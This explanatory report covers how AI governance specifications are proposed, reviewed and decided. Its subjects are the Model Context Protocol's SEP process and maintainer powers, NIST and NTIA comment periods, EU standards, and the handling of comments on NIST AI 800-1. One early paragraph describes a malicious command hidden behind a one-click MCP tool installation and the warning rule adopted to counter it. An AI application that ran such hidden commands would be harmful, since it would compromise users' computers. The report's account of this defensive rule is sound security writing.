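# Request-for-comments processes for AI governance specifications: how proposals are reviewed and who decides

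## What a request-for-comments process is and which AI specifications use one

In a request-for-comments (RFC) process, someone publishes a written proposal, others comment on it, and a person or body with the power to decide then accepts, changes or rejects it. Engineers working on the forerunner of the internet coined the name in 1969. Software projects, government agencies, standards bodies and AI companies now use versions of the process for AI governance specifications. These are documents, revised over time, that set out how AI systems or the organisations that build them should behave.

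One example is a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Some applications let users install a new tool with a single click, which could run commands on their computers without displaying them. An attacker could hide a malicious command behind the button and share the link. In *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, Delimarsky (2025) proposed that any application with one-click installation must first show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous, and proceed only if the user approves. The MCP project lists this Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), numbered SEP-1024, as Final.

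Anyone may write a proposal for such a change. Under the Model Context Protocol's current *SEP Guidelines*, it would then need a sponsor, normally a working group of contributors, and objectors would comment on the proposal's public page. The protocol's governance rules give the decision to eight Core Maintainers. A maintainer has standing authority to accept or refuse changes in an open project. Two of the eight, the Lead Maintainers, can veto anything the group decides, and Delimarsky is now one of the two. The people whose computers the rule protects can comment, or write a proposal and look for a sponsor, but being a user gives them no vote.

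### From 1969 to the AI drafts of 2026

In 1968 a handful of graduate students and staff at four American research sites began working out how their computers should exchange data over the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. They had no charter or leader. Steve Crocker, who was at UCLA, recalled in *Fifty Years of RFCs*, a retrospective edited by Flanagan, that the group half expected someone senior to take over, but nobody did. When he wrote rules for the group's notes, he worried that people would read them as a claim to authority the group lacked. He therefore specified that anyone could say anything and that nothing was official, and on a colleague's suggestion he labelled the notes "Request for Comments".

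The rules fit on about a page. In *Documentation conventions*, Crocker (1969) allowed anyone at any site to write a note, preferred timely notes to polished ones, and set the minimum length at one sentence. He reasoned that people tend to take any written statement as authoritative and hesitate to publish something rough. At this stage the process included proposals and comments but had no step for making decisions.

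A process for making decisions came later, as more people came to depend on the documents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes most internet standards, first met in January 1986. It added a separate series of working drafts in 1988 and a three-stage standards process in 1989. There are now nearly 10,000 RFCs. Participants argue over the drafts, and an RFC is the finished product, on which nobody requests comments any more, as Crocker noted in Flanagan's volume.

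Software projects copied the RFC format but chose their own decision-makers, so an outsider can learn very little from the format about who holds power. The programming language Python changes through Python Enhancement Proposals, or PEPs. In 2002, *PEP 1, PEP Purpose and Guidelines* required an author to discuss a proposal on the public mailing lists, after which the language's creator and consultants he chose accepted it, rejected it or sent it back. Python has since given the final decision to an elected Steering Council. When the Model Context Protocol project introduced its SEPs in 2025, it named Python's PEPs and the RFCs of Rust, another programming language, as models. It also gave its Lead Maintainers the title "benevolent dictator for life", which Python had dropped for its own leader.

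US agencies use "request for comment" to mean a different process, which may begin before any draft exists. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, published a notice in the Federal Register (2023) asking how companies could give outsiders reliable evidence that their AI systems are safe, legal and otherwise trustworthy. The public had 60 days to reply. NTIA said it would rely on the comments and other public engagement to draft its own report. It issued a second request about AI models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are widely available.

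The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to what the engineers did, because it often publishes a draft and takes comments on the wording. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, with comments due by 18 December. On 24 November, NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

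Since an executive order of September 2026, US agencies have used "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The new term legally covers the same technologies, and earlier documents keep their wording, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. Anyone looking for drafts therefore has to search under both names.

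### The chain of parts

Most of these procedures have the same seven parts, though some leave one out or barely perform it.

The *proposal* sets out the specific wording of a change, usually with reasons. *Admission* is the step at which someone with standing lets the proposal into formal review. Admission attracts less attention than the final decision but can matter just as much, because a proposal that isn't admitted never reaches the people who could accept it. A proposal to the Model Context Protocol goes dormant if nobody sponsors it within 180 days. Outsiders never reach this step with a NIST guideline, because the agency chooses the subject and writes the draft.

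The *comment period* is the stated time during which outsiders may send objections and suggestions. NTIA's was 60 days, and the one for NIST's draft taxonomy is 39 days. The Model Context Protocol requires at least five days before a vote on its governance rules but sets no closing date for comments on an ordinary proposal.

The comments are followed by their *disposition*, a record of whether the editors accepted, partly accepted or rejected each one, and why. Recording practices vary. The current Model Context Protocol rules make the author responsible for recording objections in the proposal itself. SEP-1024, which predates those rules, has a rationale section that mentions no objections, so a reader of the finished text cannot tell whether everyone agreed or whether nobody wrote the disagreement down.

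The *decision* is the act of accepting the text, rejecting it or sending it back. In a consensus-based decision, the participants must agree, or at least have no sustained objections. The IETF uses a looser form, rough consensus, in which the group must address every objection but need not satisfy every objector. A ballot is a formal vote of members with fixed thresholds. In a leadership-led decision, named people or a company decide after hearing comments that do not bind them. Real procedures mix these methods. In the Model Context Protocol's process, the working group seeks consensus and the result then goes to the Core Maintainers, but the process is ultimately leadership-led because the Lead Maintainers have a veto.

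*Publication* fixes the accepted text as a version that others can cite and build on. An *appeal* is a request to reconsider a decision. In the Model Context Protocol project, if a working group's lead closes a proposal, its author can appeal to the Core Maintainers. If the Core Maintainers reject it, the author can revise and resubmit it or write a competing proposal. The author cannot appeal a technical decision to anyone above the Core Maintainers. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement, the maintainers kept full control of technical direction when the project moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source software, in December 2025.

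### Five kinds of specification and their legal force

Agent protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol, have no legal force of their own. Developers follow them mainly so that their software works with everyone else's. That gives them a strong reason to use the same message format but little reason to follow a rule like SEP-1024, which doesn't change the format. An application that skips the warning it requires would still connect to every tool, so the rule depends on developers choosing to follow it.

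Voluntary government guidelines can carry weight even though they aren't directly binding. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* warned that one nonbinding NIST draft could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs judging whether a company took reasonable care. This was a commentator's forecast about a preliminary draft, and no court had adopted the benchmark. Still, the possibility gives companies a reason to argue over the wording of guidelines they don't have to follow.

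Company policies on model behaviour include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Each company can rewrite its own policy without anyone else's permission, as long as it follows the law.

A law can give voluntary technical standards legal effect. Under the EU AI Act, companies don't have to follow the standards written by the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. But a company that follows a standard the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. A code of practice works similarly but offers less certainty. Companies that make general-purpose AI models can sign the EU's code and use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance by other means.

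| Kind of specification | Who proposes | Who comments | Who decides | What binds the decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent protocol (Model Context Protocol) | Anyone who finds a sponsor, normally a working group | Anyone, on the proposal's public page | Core Maintainers; Lead Maintainers can veto | The project's own written rules |
| Voluntary government guideline (NIST drafts) | The agency | Anyone, until the closing date; for some texts, members of a consortium | The agency | Its legal mandate and presidential orders, including the one on "SI" |
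| Company document on model behaviour (Model Spec, Claude's constitution) | Company staff | People whom the company consults, and the public once the text is out | The company's leadership | General law and the company's own promises |
| Technical standard supporting a law (CEN and CENELEC) | Expert committees, at the European Commission's request | National standards bodies and, through them, the public | National standards bodies by ballot; the Commission then decides whether to list the standard | Voting thresholds and the requirements of the Act |
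| Code of practice (EU code for general-purpose AI) | Independent chairs whom the Commission's AI Office appoints | Companies, researchers and civil society groups that take part | The chairs settle the text; the Commission and member states assess it | The duties in the Act that the code has to cover |

### Being consulted, being answered and having a vote

Organisers of all five kinds can truthfully say that they took comments, and the phrase covers three quite different positions for the person commenting.

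Consultation gives people a chance to send their views to someone who may use them. NTIA's 2023 request did this, and the agency later collected the comments on a public page. A public archive lets outsiders compare the comments with the report that follows, but they have to do the comparison themselves. Consultation can also be limited to a smaller group. ExecutiveGov reported that when NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing, feedback came from a task group within NIST's consortium. Organisations have to apply to join that consortium, which had grown to about 280 members by the time FedScoop published *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

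A disposition of comments answers each commenter with a reason. The Model Context Protocol guarantees less. When the Core Maintainers send a proposal back to draft, they must record specific feedback for the author and sponsor, but someone who objected in the discussion may not get a reply. Deciders who answer an objection need not change the text, but they must give a reason, which others can then challenge.

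Few people can vote on AI specifications, and neither frequent commenting nor paying earns a vote. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation fund that now houses the Model Context Protocol, has a governing board that controls budgets and admits new projects, but individual maintainers vote on the protocol, whoever employs them. National standards bodies vote on European standards, so a company or charity that wants to influence the ballot has to work through one of them.

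Participants in the IETF do not decide by counting votes, but a single engineer with a sound technical objection can hold up a text until the group has dealt with it. Requiring the group to answer objections can give a participant more influence than a vote would, since a member who loses a ballot by a wide margin may have changed nothing.

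## A proposal from draft to decision: the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol project publishes its rules, its accepted proposals and many of the reasons behind them, so an outsider can follow a change from first draft to final text. The protocol is also widely used. When Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, its maintainers counted more than 97 million monthly downloads of the software development kits (SDKs) programmers use to build on it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it.

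Much of the specification deals with message formats, but its rules on authorisation and consent limit what AI agents may do. The authorisation rules cover how a tool's owner identifies an application requesting access and what that application may then use, while the consent rules cover when an application must stop and ask a person. The authorisation rules rest on the assumption that someone is at a browser to approve the request. In their November roadmap, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers noted that the caller is increasingly an agent, which may be acting for an absent user or starting sub-agents that should have less authority than it has. The same month, the Model Context Protocol project described a draft extension for transferring files, under which an application must get the user's approval before sending a file. If no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether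 the file can be sent.

### Writing a proposal and finding a sponsor

An author needs a SEP to add, change or remove a feature, to alter message formats, to break compatibility with existing software, or to change the project's own procedures. The Model Context Protocol's guidelines also require one for anything controversial or with several plausible designs, such as a change to how authorisation works. Bug fixes and clarifications need only an ordinary pull request, the usual way to submit an edit for review on the code-hosting site GitHub.

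The document has a fixed structure. After an abstract of about 200 words, the author explains the problem, specifies the change, gives the rationale, and states the effects on existing software and on security. Weak motivation for the change is enough by itself for rejection. The specification must be detailed enough for separate teams to write programs that work together.

The author must record objections in the rationale, along with the alternatives considered and the evidence of consensus. The person arguing for a change therefore also writes the official account of the case against it. Readers can check that account against the original comments, which stay in the pull request, but they have to read the whole thread.

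The author also needs a working prototype before the proposal can be accepted. The prototype can be rough, but a design document without code isn't enough. This requirement exposes practical problems early, but it also means that a lawyer or consumer advocate with a good idea for a consent rule has to find a programmer to build the prototype.

The next step is to persuade the working group that covers the subject. Anyone can attend and speak at its meetings, but according to the Model Context Protocol's *Contributing to MCP*, only members of the project's GitHub organisation can open pull requests on the specification. A group's leads or the proposal's sponsor can open one for a non-member and name the author.

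Working groups start with what the Model Context Protocol project calls lazy consensus. A proposal goes out with a deadline of at least five days, or ten if it is significant, and silence counts as consent. Any full member can block it by objecting in writing and either offering an alternative or explaining what would resolve the problem. A block triggers a vote in which at least half the active members must take part. A simple majority settles routine matters, while changes to the group's scope need two-thirds. If the vote doesn't resolve the dispute, the lead takes it to the Core Maintainers.

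Newcomers can argue against a proposal but can't block it. Full membership of a working group requires three months of sustained participation, a nomination from someone already in the group, and no objection from its leads or from the Core or Lead Maintainers.

Once the group agrees to sponsor the proposal, one person acts as sponsor on the group's behalf. The sponsor asks for revisions, decides when the proposal is ready, takes it to the Core Maintainers and makes nearly every change to its official status. The Core Maintainers can also sponsor proposals, but they generally sponsor only their own.

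The 2025 rules, set out in *PR-Based SEP Workflow* (Cooper and Soria Parra, 2025), let a single maintainer sponsor a proposal. SEP-3398, a September 2026 proposal that also reorganised the release schedule, introduced group sponsorship. An author now has to persuade a group, which is harder than persuading one sympathetic maintainer but depends less on whom the author knows.

### Why the project moved proposals into files

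When the project introduced SEPs in July 2025, authors posted them as GitHub issues, which are discussion threads. The maintainers explained in November that a proposal and its implementation details were often in separate places, each with its own number and discussion (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Issues also lacked the revision history of files, so it was hard to see what had changed during review and when.

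Those gaps make the process less accountable as well as less convenient. Someone who objected in August and read the accepted text in October would struggle to tell whether the author had changed the disputed sentence.

On 20 November 2025, Cooper and Soria Parra proposed storing each SEP as a file alongside the specification. Each proposal would take the number of its pull request, and version control would track every revision. The Core Maintainers approved the change by eight votes to none in a Discord poll on 28 November. Older proposals could remain as issues.

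### Review, tests and the final text

A sponsored proposal has *draft* status while people comment on the pull request. The sponsor then moves it to *in-review* and puts it on the agenda of the Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks. They consider whether the prototype works, whether the change clearly benefits people who use the protocol, and whether it has community support and fits the roadmap and design principles. They can accept it, reject it or return it to draft.

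The published rules set a voting threshold for changing the project's constitution but none for these ordinary decisions, such as changing its authorisation rules.

After a proposal is *accepted*, its author still has to write the changes to the specification and complete a reference implementation, meaning working code that others can consult. The sponsor checks the work and marks the proposal *final*. The proposal is then frozen as a historical record, and if the specification later differs from it, developers follow the specification. The other statuses are *rejected*, *withdrawn* by the author, *superseded* by a newer SEP, and *dormant*, for a proposal that didn't find a sponsor in time.

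Since 2026, many proposals also need a conformance test, a program that checks whether software follows the new rule, before they become final. SEP-2484 proposed this requirement because SDK developers had been translating English prose into code, and tests sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant SDKs disagreed. A reference implementation didn't solve this, since it demonstrates only one valid reading of the text. The proposal also requires a file that matches every "must" and "should" in the specification to a check or to a stated reason for leaving it out.

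Carleton (2026) described the July 2026 specification as the first release subject to the requirement. An SDK must pass all of the tests to reach the project's top tier and 80% of them to reach the second.

The requirement covers only behaviour that another program can observe, such as messages and login redirects. It exempts advice on making an application more secure internally and rules about what an application displays to its user. SEP-1024's warning before a one-click installation is therefore exempt. The command runs on the user's own computer, so a tool on the other end of the connection cannot detect whether the user saw a warning first. The project can test how an application identifies itself to a server far more easily than whether it asked a person for permission. Much of what protects people from an overactive agent is similarly hard to test.

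An implementer who thinks a test contradicts the specification can dispute it and, if the disagreement persists, take it to the Core Maintainers. Disputes inside working groups can also go to the Core Maintainers. The Core Maintainer who handles a working group's dispute should not work for the same organisation as anyone involved, and the group should get an initial response within five business days.

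### Who holds the power

Anyone who opens an issue or joins a discussion in the Model Context Protocol project counts as a contributor. The project's contributor ladder, adopted through a January 2026 proposal, sets out the roles above contributor.

| Role | How a person gets it | What the person can do | How a person can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | At least two to three months of activity and one accepted contribution; backing from two Members or Maintainers at different organisations, or from one Core or Lead Maintainer; no objection from Members | Open pull requests on the specification; lead a working group | Three months without contributing |
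| Maintainer | At least six months as a Member; one sponsor; approval by the Core Maintainers | Accept changes in one area of the project | Six months without contributing, after a review |
| Core Maintainer | Nomination by a majority of Core Maintainers and approval by the Lead Maintainers, or direct appointment by the Lead Maintainers | Vote on SEPs and governance; overrule Maintainers by majority | Removal by the Lead Maintainers |
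| Lead Maintainer | Founding role; remaining Lead Maintainers appoint a successor, or the Core Maintainers do if none remain | Veto any decision; appoint and remove Core Maintainers | By leaving or becoming unable to serve |

Serving the minimum time does not guarantee promotion, which is discretionary. The ladder gives two grounds for removing someone from a role: breaking the code of conduct and prolonged absence. It has no procedure for removing a Lead Maintainer whose decisions the other maintainers dislike.

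David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers were the first Lead Maintainers. Spahr-Summers now has emeritus status, which carries no duties or powers. In April 2026, the project announced that Den Delimarsky, the author of SEP-1024, had joined Soria Parra as a Lead Maintainer and that Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services had become a Core Maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Only a Lead Maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules. The proposal needs a written reason, the exact wording, at least five days for comments, and a recorded vote in which two-thirds of all Core Maintainers approve it. With eight Core Maintainers, including the Lead Maintainers, an amendment needs six votes, and any three members can block it. The six who aren't Lead Maintainers can't propose an amendment, even if they all agree.

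These rules come from a proposal of 5 December 2025. In *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, Soria Parra (2025) rejected three alternatives. Open elections for a successor might be slow and disruptive during a change of leadership. Letting any maintainer propose amendments could make the rules unstable. A comment period of around 30 days seemed excessive for a project whose Core Maintainers already met every two weeks.

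Soria Parra wrote that five days would allow for at least one meeting cycle, but a five-day window can open and close between two fortnightly meetings. The published proposal lists Soria Parra as both author and sponsor and includes no vote tally, although it requires a recorded vote for later amendments.

After the move to the Linux Foundation, the maintainers still make technical decisions, but amendments to the governance rules now also need approval from LF Projects, LLC, the legal entity that houses the project. LF Projects' policies cover matters such as trademarks.

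The maintainers hold their positions as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. In the original governance proposal, *Model Context Protocol Governance* (2025), Soria Parra explained that this was meant to prevent capture by any one organisation and to let people keep their roles when they change jobs. But both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic, as does Paul Carleton, another Core Maintainer. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) identifies two more Core Maintainers, Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft and Nick Cooper of OpenAI.

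The proposal for the Model Context Protocol's contributor ladder named organisational capture as a danger. One response is the rule that a new Member's two sponsors must come from different organisations. No comparable rule stops one employer from holding both vetoes at the top, though Anthropic's staff may well use them in everyone's interest.

### One proposal that passed and one that waited

On 7 July 2025, Carleton and Parecki proposed a new way for an AI application to identify itself to a server it has never connected to before. MCP uses OAuth, a common standard that lets a person give one application access to an account on another without sharing a password. Under the older method, dynamic client registration, the application registered itself with the server and received an identifier.

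Parecki (2025) described problems for both servers and applications. Servers had to offer a registration service with security risks that had been a major barrier to companies adopting MCP. Applications had no standard way to check whether an old registration was still valid, so some registered again each time a user logged in. The social network Mastodon had had the same problem for several years.

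Under the new proposal, SEP-991, an application uses a web address as its identifier, and the server can find a description of the application there. Carleton and Parecki presented this as an additional option. The IETF's OAuth working group adopted the underlying draft, which Parecki had co-written, in October 2025. The MCP project included the method in its specification of 25 November, about four and a half months after the proposal's date. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, gives it as the method for applications and servers with no prior relationship, which is the most common case. Dynamic registration remains mainly for compatibility with older software.

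SEP-991 had advantages that most outsiders' proposals would lack. One author had worked on the standard the project was adopting, and the other is now a Core Maintainer. Neither SEP-991 nor SEP-1024 lists a sponsor in its header. Both date from the first weeks of the process, and today's rules would require each to have a sponsor before entering formal review.

SEP-1932, which would add Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) to the protocol, has moved more slowly. When a user approves a connection, the application receives an access token, and normally anyone who steals the token can use it. DPoP ties the token to a secret cryptographic key, so a thief would need the key as well. This is especially useful for agents that keep credentials for long periods without a person watching.

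The proposal's number suggests that its author opened it in late November or early December 2025. When the Model Context Protocol maintainers published their roadmap in March 2026, the proposal was already in review but was not one of their priorities for that cycle. They cited limited capacity, not any flaw in the design. They said they wanted such work to continue and would review it as time permitted.

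By 16 November 2026, DPoP had become a priority and the roadmap called for finalising it, but the Agent Identity Working Group, which was to do that work, was still forming. Under the transition rules, a proposal that predates the new release cycle keeps its number and discussion, but a working group or the Core Maintainers must sponsor it before its next formal review.

The next specification is due on 30 March 2027, and every proposal in it must be final two and a half months earlier. If DPoP misses that deadline, it must wait for a later release, because the maintainers no longer delay the specification for late proposals. In the month before release, they accept only critical security fixes and repairs to serious defects, and each needs a full Core Maintainer vote.

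### How Python replaced its single leader

Guido van Rossum, who created Python, was its benevolent dictator for life until a dispute over PEP 572. The proposal let programmers name a value inside a larger expression with ":=". Critics thought it would make code harder to read, and the argument became long and bitter. Van Rossum was one of the proposal's three authors, and he also accepted it. On 12 July 2018 he gave up the role, telling Python's core developers that he never again wanted to fight so hard for a proposal and find that so many people despised his decisions.

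Van Rossum named no successor and left the core developers to design a new system. They compared seven proposals, voted in December for a five-member Steering Council, and elected the first council early in 2019. Van Rossum was one of its members. Under PEP 13, Python's governance document, the core developers elect a new council after each feature release. No more than two members may work for the same employer, and a two-thirds vote can remove one member or the whole council.

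The council can still accept or reject any PEP, and ordinary Python users still have no vote, but the people who maintain the language can now replace the council's members. MCP's Core Maintainers cannot replace the Lead Maintainers.

Python's experience partly supports Soria Parra's worry about elections during a change of leadership, since the project spent more than six months without a settled authority over proposals. But its developers had to invent their system after the leader left. A project that wrote its election rules in advance could move much faster.

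### Speed, coherence and the sponsor's filter

Small groups of maintainers can act quickly. The move from issues to files went from proposal to approval in eight days, and it fixed a problem that contributors had complained about. A larger electorate could also have approved it, but would probably have taken longer.

The maintainers also have to keep the parts of the protocol consistent. They noted in the November 2026 roadmap that several working groups were developing ways for a server to report that a job was still running. If each group designed its own method for cancelling a job or reporting an error, developers would have to support them all. A participant in one group could easily miss the conflict, so it helps to have people who are responsible for the whole specification. This is also the best argument for reviewing proposals by roadmap priority instead of in the order they arrive,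 even though doing so delayed DPoP.

The process is weakest before a proposal reaches the Core Maintainers. If a working group's lead closes a proposal, the lead must give written reasons and the author can appeal. If no group agrees to sponsor it, the proposal goes dormant after 180 days, and nobody has to explain why. The idea may have been bad, the groups may have been busy, or their members may have disliked the author. The author has no decision to appeal, but can revive the proposal by finding a sponsor later.

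A new working group and its leads need the backing of two Core Maintainers or one Lead Maintainer. An author whose subject falls outside every existing group therefore needs that backing for a new group before the proposal can get a sponsor.

The filter is partly public. Unsponsored proposals sit in public pull requests under a label asking for support, and working groups must hold open meetings and publish notes. But the Model Context Protocol's official index of proposals is misleading on its own. It lists 45 final SEPs and one accepted SEP, but no rejected, withdrawn or dormant ones, so readers can't use it to work out a success rate. They can't count unsuccessful proposals from gaps in the numbering either, because SEPs share their numbers with ordinary pull requests and issues.

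*MCP Group Governance and Charter Template* (Soria Parra and Novotny, 2025) draws on community interviews in which contributors raised related complaints. They were unsure what a working group could decide for itself, which led to hesitation and bottlenecks. Groups that got stuck had no clear way out, and some abandoned their work. The rules on deadlines, votes and escalation respond to these problems and should help authors whose proposals a group has taken up.

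They do less for an author whom every group ignores. The maintainers could narrow that gap without giving up control of the protocol by listing dormant proposals in the index and asking the relevant group to explain in a sentence why it declined to sponsor each one. That would take some of the reviewers' scarce time, but far less than a full review, and it would let outsiders see whether safety proposals were failing on their merits or for lack of a sponsor.

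## How comments are collected, sorted and answered

Objections to a Model Context Protocol proposal stay in a public thread beside the text. Government agencies and standards bodies mostly receive letters, and one letter may mix praise, spelling corrections and a demand to rethink the whole document. Staff must split these letters into a list of separate points before anyone can answer them. They do this after comments close and before the decision, usually out of public view, and they can lose an objection at any stage.

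### From letters to a list of points

Staff first log each letter with its sender and date. NIST sometimes publishes the log. For a 2024 draft plan on international AI standards, NIST listed letters from OpenAI, Lockheed Martin, the RAND Corporation and several private individuals. Tennessee's attorney general and 13 other states share one line, the same as an individual gets. A log like this shows that a letter arrived, but not whether anyone acted on it.

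Staff then group duplicate comments together and answer each group once, because organised campaigns can send thousands of copies of one letter. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended in 2021 that they consider using software for this. Near-copies need more care, because a supporter may have added an original paragraph to the standard text.

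Staff then split each letter into single points, though some comment forms make the commenter do this. In 2019, staff at the GSA, the US government's property and purchasing agency, commented on a NIST plan for AI standards using a form with one row per point. They filled in 21 rows, with columns for the line of the draft, the reason for a change and the change itself. The form required specific replacement wording, which is hard to write for something a draft leaves out. GSA staff left that column blank in many rows, including one asking whether the plan should deal with fairness more fully.

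Staff then classify each point as editorial, technical or general. Editorial comments concern wording that doesn't affect the meaning, technical comments concern what the text requires, and general comments concern the whole document, such as its scope. The class usually determines who handles the point. An editor can fix a spelling mistake alone, but a subject expert has to judge a technical objection, and a change of scope goes to whoever leads the project. Small edits are easy to misclassify. For example, changing "should" to "must" looks editorial but turns advice into a requirement.

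Finally, someone writes the disposition, with a verdict and a reason for each point. The standard template of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a column for these answers, but the form that the GSA staff used did not.

The following table shows four invented comments on an invented guideline that AI developers should report a serious incident "within 72 hours of its occurrence".

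| No. | Sender | Class | Comment | Disposition and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 copies of a trade association's letter | Technical | Developers can't find the cause of an incident in 72 hours | Partly accepted: a short notice is due in 72 hours and a full report in 15 days, since the agency needs an early warning |
| 2 | One engineer | Technical | The clock starts when the incident happens, so a developer who discovers it on day five is already late | Accepted: the clock now starts at discovery |
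| 3 | A consumer group, first point | Editorial | Section 2 has "serious incident" and section 5 has "major incident" | Accepted: "serious" throughout |
| 4 | The same consumer group, second point | General | The guideline should also cover incidents during training | Rejected: the agency's mandate for this text covers only released systems |

The last column lets the consumer group dispute the agency's reading of its mandate. Without that column, the group would know only that the final text didn't mention training.

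### The two drafts of NIST AI 800-1

NIST AI 800-1 is a set of voluntary guidelines for companies that build dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that could also do dangerous work such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then the part of NIST that dealt with advanced AI, published the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on 26 July 2024. The draft set seven objectives, from anticipating misuse before building a model to telling the public how the company manages the risk. It recommended practices for each objective, and for most practices it listed documents that could show whether a company had followed them.

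Comments closed on 9 September. Think tanks, civil liberties groups, AI safety organisations and business groups such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) submitted comments. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts sent feedback.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025 and allowed another two months for comments. NIST listed five main updates. The institute had added an appendix on ways to test models, and two more appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyberattacks. It had emphasized marginal risk more, meaning the extra danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. It had also adapted the guidelines for developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download,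 and written advice for other companies in the supply chain.

NIST summarised the changes but did not publish how it resolved each comment. A reader has to compare the letter with both drafts to find out what happened to a particular request.

### What happened to risk thresholds

NIST's list omitted the most important change. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised each developer to identify what level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable and to set a threshold for each way a malicious person might use the model. The developer could share these thresholds with outsiders, who could then have compared its later decisions with limits it had set in advance.

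The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised these thresholds. Two other commenters objected to them for different reasons. One objection came from Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They thought it sensible for a developer to set risk thresholds, but considered risk estimates too unreliable to decide whether to release a model. They preferred to rely mainly on capability thresholds, where a developer tests what a model can do and releases it only if it lacks certain dangerous capabilities or has adequate safeguards.

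The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade association with nearly 400 members, raised the business objection in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). It called a company's own risk tolerance a subjective benchmark and predicted that people would come to expect zero risk. Developers of open models would find that expectation especially hard to meet because they have less control over how others use their models.

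In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute replaced the practice with advice to match the capabilities developers expected a model to have with the safeguards those capabilities would need. GovAI also proposed linking capabilities to safeguards, but it wanted developers to fix in advance the test results that would trigger extra safeguards, which the institute didn't recommend. The institute still mentioned a developer's "risk tolerance", but didn't advise developers to decide beforehand what would be unacceptable. The advice on releasing models also became softer. In the first draft, a developer that couldn't manage the risk was to consider modifying, delaying or cancelling the release. The equivalent passage in the second draft mentions only modifying or delaying it.

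Judging by the text, the institute partly accepted GovAI's request, but outsiders can't tell whether GovAI caused the change. The institute may have been responding to SIIA or another commenter, or its staff may have changed their minds.

In March 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked the institute to recommend that companies determine unacceptable risk levels before measuring risk. This request was very close to the passage the group had praised six months earlier, which had since been removed. A disposition would have given the reason for the removal, and the group could have responded to it directly.

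### Requests that succeeded and requests that didn't

Other requests are easier to trace. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* proposed reordering the seven objectives to follow a model's life from planning to release and beyond. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) noted the need for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) warned that misuse could spread through networks of AI agents. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, recalled in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation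 Models* that it had asked for attention to companies other than the original developer.

| Request on the first draft | Who made it | What the second draft contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover companies beyond the original developer | SIIA, CDT | A new section with advice for eight groups, from cloud providers to the public | Taken up |
| Mention physical security as well as cybersecurity | Schuett and colleagues | Planning advice that now includes physical security | Taken up |
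| Arrange the objectives by a model's lifecycle | IAPS | The same order, plus a diagram placing each objective in the lifecycle | Partly taken up |
| Label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance exists | SIIA | A note that current science may not allow developers to meet every objective fully, but no such label | Partly taken up |
| Ask developers of the most capable models for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release | Schuett and colleagues | Advice to give evidence that planned safeguards are adequate, but no safety case | Mostly not taken up |
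| Address the risks of AI agents | Schuett and colleagues, Center for Data Innovation | Monitoring advice that doesn't mention agents | Not taken up |
| Provide guidance on misalignment | Center for AI Policy, MIRI | A footnote excluding accidental harm | Not taken up in this document |

The last request was mainly about future documents, so the footnote wasn't a full refusal. The footnote stated the limits of this text, and CDT thanked the institute for making them explicit. The institute gave no equivalent explanation to commenters who wrote about agents.

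Commenters can easily claim too much credit for changes like these. SIIA asked for a marginal-risk approach and the second draft put more emphasis on one, but SIIA was quoting a recent NTIA report that recommended it. NIST had also already told developers in the first draft to compare a model with other tools available to an attacker. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, announced that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations without identifying which ones, so readers can't check the claim against the drafts.

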